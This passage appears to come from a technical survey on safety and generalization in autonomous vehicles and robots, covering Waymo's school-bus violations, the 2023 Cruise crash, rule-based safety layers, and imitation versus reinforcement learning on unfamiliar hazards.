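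A session like this is small-scale oversampling, and recordings of seven different buses could help a car recognize stop arms and flashing lights from more angles and distances. But the fault in the recall report occurred when the car was already waiting and the software misjudged the surrounding traffic, not because it failed to recognize a bus. A parking lot has no line of drivers behind the bus or side street blocked by it unless the engineers stage them.

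Four hours is also too short to show that a rare fault is gone. In January, Waymo said that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide. If that means at least 2,000, Austin's count of 1.5 violations a week comes to less than one per 1,000 encounters, though the true rate was probably higher because this leaves out incidents in other cities. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes without a failure, and to fit those into four hours, each of the two cars would have had to complete a pass about every ten seconds.

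Violations seem to have become less frequent in Austin. The district's total rose from 19 to 24 by mid-January, or five violations in about eight weeks, although the winter holidays account for part of the drop. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman was unimpressed by talk of "material improvement", which he called "easier to get when you're 10x worse than you need to be".

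### The remote assistant's wrong answer

The best-documented violation happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order changes, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, on a road with two through-lanes in each direction and no median. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

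Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. Before the assistant answered, a fourth vehicle overtook the Waymo car on its right. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo car followed, but nobody crashed. Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route.

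The January 12 failure differs from the one in the recall report. The car stopped correctly, but when it asked a person whether the signals were active, it got a wrong answer. A strict rule to wait while the signals are active would not have helped if the software took that answer as fact. The parking-lot recordings might have been more useful, because a car that reliably recognized the signals would not have needed to ask.

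The scene would also make a bad demonstration. Five other drivers passed the bus, so a policy trained to copy them would learn to do the same. Footage from the bus is no better, since its stop-arm cameras are there to record drivers who fail to stop. If Waymo used its assistants' answers as training labels, the software would learn from the wrong "No" that active signals were inactive. Engineers can remove or relabel such recordings once they find them, but a search for collisions and near misses could overlook this one because no collision occurred.

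A collision penalty has the same weakness. Under the reward in Waymo's 2022 experiment, a car that passed a stopped bus at a distance of more than a meter would have received no penalty. For RL to teach the car to wait, engineers would have to include the traffic law in the reward, or simulate children running out from behind the bus often enough that waiting earned more reward than passing.

The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

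### Comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Human drivers set a low standard. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that they illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year in the United States.

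When Waymo's total in Austin reached 24 citations, the school district had issued more than 7,000 that school year, so Waymo accounted for about 0.3 percent. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, an assistant chief of the district's police acknowledged that this seemed a small share, but said that about 98 percent of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The School Transportation News opinion article *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* puts the share of repeat offenders at 1 percent.

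Neither comparison is fair. Waymo's share of citations means little without its share of the traffic around school buses, and a few hundred taxis might make up less than 0.3 percent of the cars on the road. The repeat rate compares one person with a whole fleet. A commuter may meet a stopped bus only occasionally, and someone cited in December had little time left in the semester to offend again, while Waymo's cars met buses all over the city every school day. A useful comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets.

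A ticket affects only the driver who receives it, but a software update changes every car in the fleet, so one successful correction should have ended this kind of violation everywhere. The violations after November 17 are therefore more troubling than their number alone would make them.

### The federal query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query to review whether the remedy was adequate and why incidents continued. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when the update was complete.

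Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. If the total includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 incidents must have come later, four times as many as the district had reported by mid-January. But NHTSA's public summary lists only eight citations from Austin, so the total may omit some of the early violations.

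Most of the incidents happened after the update, which shows that it did not eliminate illegal passes, whatever their cause. The cars did not necessarily get worse, however. The behavior in the recall report had been widespread for only about two months when Waymo finished installing the correction, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. Incidents could therefore have become less frequent and still outnumbered the earlier ones.

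Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents could have happened before March or gone without a citation. The period also includes the summer vacation, and a citation normally requires a camera or a police officer. Waymo has not published a rate of violations per encounter, which would show whether its vehicles had improved. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed a discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

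### How the cars learned to wait

None of these documents explains how Waymo taught its cars to behave around school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for, among other things, every related design change since March 2020, the number of stopped school buses each car had met, and the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant may decide to proceed. Waymo's answers might show whether the waiting behavior came from demonstrations, rewards or hand-written rules. The spaces for comparable details are blank in the public copy of Waymo's answers to a separate NHTSA request, about school zones.

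The case shows that software can prioritize another aim over the correct response, and that a change elsewhere in the software can expose this conflict. It is not evidence that imitation or RL failed on a rare danger. Engineers could add a separate check that blocks any plan to pass an active school bus, but the check would still depend on detecting that the signals were on.

None of the incidents involved a new kind of event. The fleet had encountered stopped school buses before, although Waymo has not disclosed how many its training data contained. The bus across a driveway in Atlanta and the waiting car that seemed to be in the way were at most new combinations of familiar elements.

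## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and the limits of hand-written rules

Waymo's cars passed school buses because two sensible aims conflicted. A prescribed response can also go wrong when the software misjudges what has just happened. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

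### How the car chose its response

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software's Collision Detection Subsystem detected collisions and chose what the car did next. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed still. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was (front or side, for example) and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and may cause another crash.

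*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A woman crossing against the signal had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 miles per hour. The Cruise car's left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped less than two seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over.

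The subsystem had classified the impact as a side collision. The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute but could no longer track her reliably after the other vehicle hit her. The car's body then hid much of her from its lidar. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them. The recall report links the fault to crashes in which the person hit is low on the ground ahead of the car. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

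The car reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped after the woman's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Had it not stopped, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

A learned response might not have been better. The investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. But demonstrations of this are very scarce. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision. The RL systems from Xiaomi and CaRL end a simulated drive at the first collision, so their policies get no training in what to do afterward.

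### How many miles it would have taken to find the fault

Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that such collisions are rarer than that takes 30 million to 300 million miles without one.

Driving these distances would also give a 95 percent chance of encountering the fault at least once. All 950 recalled vehicles, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would have needed between seven and a half weeks and 17 months to cover them. A million miles of testing would have had at most a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault, and a vehicle would have had to hit someone to reveal it.

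A staged test with a dummy lying in front of the car could have found the fault much sooner, but only if someone had thought to run it. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash. Once the company knew what to look for, it needed only about three weeks of simulation and searching old driving data to work out when the fault could recur.

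Cruise updated the same subsystem and said that an updated car would have stayed still on October 2. The recall report doesn't specify whether engineers added an exception for people on the ground or made staying still the default after any unclear impact. Either change would fix this case, but only the new default would also cover cases nobody had thought of. Cruise has since gone out of business, so the update doesn't have a long record on the road.

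### SafetyNet: rules that check a learned planner

A rule might have helped before the impact. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other precautions for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A separate check enforcing this law could have overridden the model's prediction.

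Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, built a system with checks of this kind at Toyota's Woven Planet. A planner learned by imitation from 300 hours of human driving. Before the car followed a planned path, a rule-based layer checked it in three ways:

- whether the car could physically follow the path, given limits on acceleration and steering;
- whether the path broke a traffic rule, such as by running a red light or leaving the road;
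- whether it came too close to the predicted position of another road user.

If the path failed any check, the layer generated simple alternatives, such as keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, or making an emergency stop. It discarded any that failed the same checks and chose the remaining one closest to the original plan.

In simulation, the layer cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, a 95 percent reduction. Close calls fell by 40 percent, but the car fell well behind the human driver's pace 29.5 percent more often. The layer also kept collisions low when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving and drove badly without it.

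The rate is still about one collision every 220 miles, although passing within 5 centimeters of an obstacle or the road's edge counted as a collision. In one of the remaining failures, the learned planner had brought the car close to the center line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Each path had passed the checks until no comfortable alternative was left. The team also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers, which is far too short a distance to measure a crash rate. The rule-based layer was in control 7.9 percent of the time on those drives.

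Waymo now describes a similar arrangement in its own cars. The main driving software proposes paths, and a separate onboard system checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. This validation layer is based on AI and uses techniques from RL, so it isn't simply a list of hand-written rules. Waymo has not published how often the layer blocks a path, what the car does instead, or whether the layer covers stopped school buses.

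### The rule-based planner that won the nuPlan challenge

Hand-written rules can also control the car directly. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the winner of the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which beat 24 other entries. Its driving component, PDM-Closed, has no learned parts. It finds the center line of the lane it should follow and assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction. It then generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even the best path leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

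On nuPlan's general scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73. The winning entry also had a learned component, added to improve a separate score for predicting the human driver's path. It changed only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never used for steering.

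The benchmark suited PDM-Closed in several ways. The planner received the exact positions of all road users, and its scoring formula closely resembled the benchmark's. The reactive traffic followed the same car-following formula (IDM) that the planner used to generate its paths. *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that rule-based planners scored lower when the simulated traffic behaved more realistically. Learned planners have also caught up, with Xiaomi's teacher scoring 94 and 95 on the same general scenarios.

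Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, tested planners on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenes. They made the scenes by adding construction cones, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and other complications to nuPlan recordings, and none of the planners had trained on the altered scenes. The score of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, fell from 92 to 42. It scored 0 at accident sites because it stopped behind the wreck and stayed there. It still beat every learned planner in the test, the best of which scored 25.

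The 30 lane-change scenes help explain this result. PDM-Closed never hit anything or left the road, but it never reached its target lane either, because it can't change lanes. Part of its clean record comes from never attempting the difficult maneuver. Another rule-based planner, which could change lanes, reached the right lane in 52 percent of these scenes but avoided collisions in only 80 percent. When the researchers let a language model choose maneuvers for PDM-Closed to carry out, the overall score rose to 53, but it had some collisions in the lane-change scenes.

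Better rules later recovered most of the lost performance. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended PDM-Closed with lane changes, a new route search at every step, and a library of paths taken from human driving. It also let the planner relax the rules about staying on the correct side and within the drivable area when something blocked the way. The revised planner scored 72 on interPlan, compared with 40 for the best purely learned planner, and a hybrid of the two approaches scored 74. However, the designers knew how the older planner had failed, so these results show how well engineers can repair rules after seeing a failure, not that the original rules could handle the unexpected.

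### Constraints and scripts

These examples use rules in two ways. A constraint forbids an outcome, such as moving while a person might be under the car, and leaves the system free to choose among the remaining actions. A script prescribes a response to a recognized situation, such as pulling over after a side collision. Constraints probably carry over better to new situations, because a ban on hitting solid objects covers objects that nobody listed, while a script depends on the system recognizing the situation.

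The Cruise crash gives some support to this view. By the time the car braked, the software no longer reliably recognized the woman as a pedestrian. The car braked because something was in the road ahead, and it later stopped because a wheel was slipping, without diagnosing the cause. Both safeguards acted late, but neither needed to identify the woman. The decision to pull over depended on classifying the collision correctly, which the software failed to do.

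Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, provide a more systematic test. They added five constraints to a planner trained by imitation, covering obstacles on its path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Most of these turn a distance into a speed limit. If the car can brake at *a* meters per second squared and has *d* meters of clear road, its speed must not exceed

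*v* = √(2*ad*).

For example, with braking of 6 meters per second squared and a gap of 12 meters, the limit is 12 meters per second, about 27 miles per hour. If the planner's command would break a constraint, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted command.

The test used 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Each pair had the same hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar objects or layouts. The guard made little difference on familiar routes, where the success rate went from 93.3 to 92.3 percent. On unfamiliar routes, the success rate rose from 70.7 to 81.3 percent, and collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes. The radar check helped with unknown objects because it didn't need to identify them. The unguarded results came from a public leaderboard, though, so some of the difference could come from variation between runs.

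The guard also made the car slower and caused more timeouts. In one case the planner steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car there. The car therefore still needs something else to do when a constraint blocks its plan. For this reason, *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) includes a fallback policy in its definition of a safety filter. The usual fallback is braking, itself a simple script, which may be wrong on a railroad crossing.

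Constraints also fail when the sensors or predictions they rely on fail. A rule against driving over people would not have stopped the Cruise car if the software treated a person it could no longer detect as absent. Koopman recommends that after a crash, a car locate everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves. Losing track of someone then becomes a reason to stay still. On interPlan, PDM-Closed hit some jaywalkers because it checked for collisions only two seconds ahead, which in two scenes was too late to avoid them.

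One result from the paired routes is evidence against always ranking constraints above scripts. A planner that used rules for the entire drive, with exact information from the simulator, lost only 1.8 percent of its combined score on unfamiliar routes. The guarded planner lost 9.8 percent and the unguarded one 18.4 percent. Scripts can therefore work well on new routes when the hazard is of a known type and the car has the exact position of everything around it. None of these experiments compared constraints and scripts with the same sensors on the same new scenes. The evidence favors broad constraints that don't depend on identifying the danger, provided that stopping is safe.

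SafetyNet's simulations and nuPlan's general scenarios tested kinds of situations already present in training. The altered routes and most interPlan scenes combined familiar elements in new ways. So did the Cruise crash, which involved a pedestrian, a neighboring car and a collision. The accident sites in interPlan came closest to a new kind of event, because crashed vehicles rarely, if ever, appear in driving datasets. Seven of the eight existing planners scored zero at those sites.

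## Robot arms: demonstrations and reinforcement learning on unseen objects

The driving tests usually changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what kind of novelty a method can handle. With a simulated robot arm, researchers can change the table, the object or the arm's starting position separately. They can also train the same model once by imitation and once by RL, and compare the results.

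Many of these experiments use vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model is pretrained on images and text, mostly from the internet, and then trained on recordings of robots at work. It receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the apple on the plate", and outputs the arm's next small movement. Developers usually adapt it to a new task by SFT on demonstrations. Some researchers expect RL to generalize better than SFT, as others have argued it does for language models.

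### The same arm trained two ways

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenVLA, an open-source model. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a named object from a table and put it on a yellow plate. The training scenes used 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, with the object and plate in random positions.

A motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm, supplied the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues trained imitation policies on between a few hundred and 64,000 demonstrations. Success stopped improving at about 16,000, both in the training scenes and on unseen objects and tables, so they used the policy trained on 16,000 as the baseline.

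The RL policy first copied only 140 demonstrations, then practiced with PPO, the method Xiaomi used for its driving teacher. It received 0.1 points for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 point for placing it on the plate, with no penalties. On unseen objects and tables, it overtook the baseline after about 400,000 steps of practice and was 42.6 percent better by the end of training. The 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 315,000 steps, so RL did not need vastly more experience to match the baseline.

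However, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the RL training in this experiment as significantly more expensive than SFT. GRPO and DPO, two other RL methods that are popular for language models, did much worse than PPO.

The 42.6 percent lead also overstates how much better RL handles novelty. Liu and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable in the training scenes, but in their detailed results RL succeeded 93.8 percent of the time there and imitation 78.1 percent. RL was therefore already 20 percent better, in relative terms, in the training scenes, which accounts for about half of its lead.

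### Results by type of novelty

The table gives success rates in percent for the main tests. The last two columns show how far each policy's success rate fell, as a share of its rate in the training scenes.

| Change from training | Imitation | RL | Lost by imitation | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 93.8 | – | – |
| **Appearance** | | | | |
| New table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 | 8 | 10 |
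| Texture over object, plate and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 | 29 | 33 |
| Texture over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 | 35 | 29 |
| **Meaning** | | | | |
| New object | 45.3 | 71.4 | 42 | 24 |
| New receptacle instead of the plate | 61.5 | 75.0 | 21 | 20 |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 | 14 | 5 |
| Choice between two new objects | 29.7 | 57.8 | 62 | 38 |
| Choice between two new receptacles | 45.8 | 59.9 | 41 | 36 |
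| **Execution** | | | | |
| Object and plate outside the usual area | 56.8 | 80.7 | 27 | 14 |
| Arm starts in a new pose | 33.9 | 79.7 | 57 | 15 |
| Object moves during the task | 28.6 | 74.5 | 63 | 21 |

RL handled changes in appearance no better than imitation did. Across all five appearance tests, including two with fainter textures, each policy's success rate fell by about 18 percent on average. With a strong texture over the object, plate and arm, the imitation policy grasped the correct object slightly more often than the RL policy. Liu and colleagues suspect that neither method teaches a policy to ignore visual changes beyond what it learns from the variety of tables in its training.

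In the tests of meaning, RL's advantage was largest with new objects and new wording. With a new receptacle, both policies' success rates fell by about a fifth. According to the researchers, trial and error taught the RL policy a way of grasping that depends less on the particular object. The receptacle result fits this explanation, because a better grasp doesn't help with an unfamiliar receptacle.

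The difference was greatest in execution, where imitation lost 49 percent of its success on average and RL lost 17 percent.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The test in which the object moves suggests why practice helps. Five steps into each attempt, the simulator moved the object to a random place on the table. OpenVLA receives only the current image, so it cannot detect that the object moved and must act with the arm in the wrong place relative to the object. The arm also ends up in the wrong place whenever it misses a grasp, so the RL policy had often encountered such positions during practice. The planner's demonstrations probably contained none, and the imitation policy continued as if the object had not moved.

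Recordings of other attempts show the same difference. With one unseen object, the imitation policy kept trying to grasp the object when it was already holding it, while the RL policy lifted it and finished the task. During training, the RL policy also moved through a larger area and turned its gripper to a wider range of angles than the demonstrations covered.

If this explanation is right, much of RL's advantage comes from the states it trained in, and demonstrations that covered those states might work equally well. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because all their demonstrations came from the planner. Going beyond 16,000 demonstrations made no difference, so the demonstrations may have lacked examples of recovery.

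### DAgger and human takeovers

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy for compounding errors collects such examples. Their procedure is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to.
3. Ask the expert what action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain the policy on the whole set.
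5. Repeat from step 2 with the new policy, and keep the version that performs best.

Suppose the gripper closes two centimeters to the left of a cup. The original demonstrations have no example of this, because the expert never missed. After one round of DAgger, the data include the miss and the correct response, which is to open the gripper, move right and try again.

People find this kind of labeling difficult. A robot arm may need 50 commands a second, and someone who isn't controlling the arm can't see the effect of each correction. Human-gated DAgger is a more practical version. A person watches the robot, takes over when it errs, and hands control back after solving the problem. The person's actions during the takeover become new demonstrations. Hu and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot, which did much better with these corrections than with fixed recordings alone.

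Takeovers are less helpful for rare dangers. They cover only the hazards the robot meets while someone is watching, and the person has to react before the harm occurs. A person who takes over early prevents damage, but the policy then gets no example of how to recover from the worst situations.

### Demonstrations, takeovers and reward on real robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has combined takeovers with RL in a method called RECAP. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) tested it on a two-armed robot that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. The robot's model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks.

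For each task, the model first copies demonstrations. The robot then makes many attempts, and people mark each one as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a person takes over to correct mistakes. The reward is −1 for every step, which favors faster attempts, and a failed attempt gets a large penalty at the end. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

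The value function makes it possible to judge individual actions. For a stretch of *N* steps, the advantage is

*A* = (reward during the *N* steps) + *V*(after) − *V*(before),

where *V* is the predicted reward still to come. Suppose that *V* is −100 before the robot picks up a cup and −80 ten steps later. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the robot got ahead of schedule by ten steps. If the robot drops the cup and *V* falls to −150, the advantage is −60.

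The model then trains to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, each with a label showing whether its advantage was above a threshold. Actions from takeovers always get the positive label. To let the robot learn from its failures without copying them, the software sets the label to positive when the robot works on its own, so the model produces the kind of action that went better than expected.

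RECAP roughly halved the failure rate on the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, compared with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. It also more than doubled successes per hour. The final success rate was above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

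The experiments don't show how much the takeovers contributed. For box assembly, each round of training used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers, and two rounds doubled the number of boxes per hour. But training with reward also worked without takeovers. After two rounds of 300 unaided attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, output rose by 50 percent. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, and after two rounds of 600 unaided attempts it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues think corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the task, people correct inconsistently, and takeovers do little to improve speed. They use corrections mainly for large mistakes.

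### When success hides unsafe contact

In most of these experiments, a failure was a dropped object, a badly folded shirt or an attempt that ran out of time. The results are therefore much more relevant to unfamiliar situations than to dangerous ones. The rewards also did not depend on how the robot reached its goal, so an arm that knocked over a glass on the way to the plate could still receive the full reward.

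*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured safety separately from task success for 18 policies performing simulated tabletop tasks. An attempt counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, an uninvolved object moved more than 5 millimeters, or a carried object tilted more than 15 degrees. Fifteen of the policies succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, yet 18 to 28 percent of their attempts were unsafe. The two policies trained with RL were unsafe in 22 and 24 percent of attempts, no better than many imitation policies.

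Some of these limits may be too strict, since in one kitchen task every successful attempt by every policy broke at least one. Fan and colleagues reduced unsafe attempts through training. They collected 607 pairs of successful attempts in which only one was safe, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. Unsafe attempts fell from 15.0 to 9.2 percent on average, while success fell only from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

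A yes/no limit also treats a light knock and a hard blow alike once both exceed it. The simulator that Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built for 32 household tasks gives every object a health score of 100 and subtracts

damage = *k* × max(load − threshold, 0)

at each step, where the load depends on the contact forces. An egg has a low threshold and a high *k*, while a sturdier object has the reverse. The simulator calculates damage from heat and liquids in a similar way. These scores can serve as penalties in RL, but they also help with demonstrations. When Balaji and colleagues showed people the damage while they controlled the robot, the people gave safer demonstrations on several tasks.

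### A penalty that adjusts itself

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of teaching a simulated household robot to avoid damage. The robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both, in rooms with narrow corners, fragile items, knives near table edges and active stoves. The main measure was the average number of safety violations per attempt, so repeated collisions each counted.

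Their own method is constrained RL. Engineers set a limit *b* on the average number of violations, and training adjusts the penalty λ to meet it. In a simple version, each round of training changes the penalty to

λ ← max(0, λ + α(*c* − *b*)),

where *c* is the current average and α is a small constant. The penalty rises while the robot commits too many violations and falls once it is under the limit.

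| Training | Find: success | Find: violations | Pick up: success | Pick up: violations | Find and pick up: success | Find and pick up: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 43% | 13.5 | 86% | 10.3 | 14% | 14.0 |
| RL for success only | 82% | 12.4 | 91% | 7.1 | 61% | 43.4 |
| RL with a fixed penalty | 75% | 4.8 | 92% | 7.5 | 45% | 18.2 |
| Constrained RL | 87% | 1.9 | 93% | 0.4 | 64% | 8.1 |

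On the hardest task, RL that rewarded only success had three times as many violations as imitation. A robot that gets further through a task has more opportunities to hit things, and the reward did not penalize collisions.

The gap was wider when the robot received unfamiliar goals and instructions that almost no policy could complete. RL that rewarded only success averaged 71.7 violations, compared with 14.6 for imitation and 2.2 for constrained RL. The robot trained with constraints tended to explore cautiously and then stop, while the others kept colliding with things. RL without a penalty for harm can therefore make a robot more dangerous in unfamiliar situations, even though Liu and colleagues found that it made a robot arm more capable in them.

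Constrained RL still depended on encountering hazards during training. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train policies in simple rooms without the special hazards, violations on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly more than with a fixed penalty. The limit on violations also applies to an average, so a policy could satisfy it without learning to prevent a very rare catastrophe.

A later method, *ShieldVLA* (2026), estimates which states are safe to act in. It trains the robot to pursue its goal while in those states and to recover when it is close to leaving them. The paper reports 57 percent lower safety costs than SafeVLA on average, and more successes.

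### Obstacles in new places

*SafeDojo* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing all these approaches on unseen hazards. It took one policy that had learned from collision-free demonstrations, trained copies of that policy with obstacles near the target object, then tested them with obstacles farther away but in the arm's path. It counted only attempts that succeeded without a collision.

The imitation policy did this in 43.4 percent of attempts. RL for task success reached about the same rate, 43.3 percent, while constrained RL reached 49.5 percent. SafeDojo, which also uses constrained RL but trains the policy inside a world model to avoid real collisions, reached 49.6 percent. On a real arm, it completed tasks without a collision in an average of 70 percent of attempts across five tasks, though the number of trials was modest.

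A hand-built filter that corrects unsafe movements did worst, at 30.5 percent, mainly because the arm completed fewer tasks with it. But *VLSA* (2025), which introduced the filter, reports that with a different model the filter raised the share of collision-free attempts from 18.7 to 77.9 percent and also increased task success. How well the filter works seems to depend heavily on the policy it corrects and on how accurately it locates obstacles.

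Most of these tests used new combinations of familiar elements. Liu and colleagues changed the objects, tables and positions but kept the task the same, and SafeDojo moved its obstacles. Physical Intelligence's shirt-collar test, like most of its other measurements, covered a difficult case that was present in training. None of the tests isolated a new kind of event, such as a child's hand reaching into the arm's path, and the scenes that Fan and colleagues scored for safety contained no people.

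## Drones and office agents trained to copy a safe teacher

The household robots trained only for success became better at their tasks but also more dangerous. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) asked whether a learner that copies a teacher that does every task safely can avoid this problem and be safe on tasks the teacher never demonstrated. They found that safe behavior carried over to new tasks much less well than the ability to do them. They argue that better training may not be enough, because the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the ordinary way does.

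### Why safe behavior can be harder to extend to new tasks

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a drone has drifted a distance *x* off course. Half of the drift remains after each step, the controller adds a correction *u*, and the wind adds a push *w*:

*x*(next) = 0.5*x* + *u* + *w*.

Each step carries a penalty of *qx*² + *u*². The task is defined by *q*, and a high *q* makes staying on course more important. The controller always corrects in proportion to the drift, with *u* = −*kx*, so a learner that can handle every task has to know the right *k* for every *q*.

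An unsafe teacher, in the sense used here, ignores the risk of bad wind. It chooses the *k* that works best when pushes are random and tend to cancel out. A safe teacher chooses the *k* with the lowest cost under the worst wind of a given total energy. For *k* up to 0.5, the worst wind is a long, steady push. The drift then settles at *w*/(0.5 + *k*), and the cost of each step is

(*q* + *k*²)*w*² / (0.5 + *k*)².

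This is lowest at *k* = 2*q*. The safe *k* therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 as *q* increases from 0 to 0.25. It stays at 0.5 for higher *q*, because a stronger correction would overshoot. The unsafe *k* rises more slowly, to 0.12 at *q* = 0.25 and 0.27 at *q* = 1.

Now suppose a learner has seen only the tasks *q* = 0 and *q* = 1 and draws a straight line between them. It matches either teacher perfectly on those two tasks. At *q* = 0.25, however, its guess is off by 0.05 if it copied the unsafe teacher and by 0.375, more than seven times as much, if it copied the safe one.

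### What the theorem proves

Slutzky and colleagues proved a version of this for systems with many dimensions. They compare Lipschitz constants, which measure the steepest rate at which the right controller changes as the task changes. In the example, the constant is 2 for the safe teacher and 0.67 for the unsafe one. In general, the safe constant is at least

α³ / [ ‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖) ]

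times the unsafe constant. Here ‖*A*‖ measures how much of a disturbance remains after each step, ‖*B*‖ how strongly the controls act, and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ how cheap they are to use. The factor α, at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of these three quantities coincide in one direction. The multiplier has no upper limit, because ‖*A*‖ can be close to zero.

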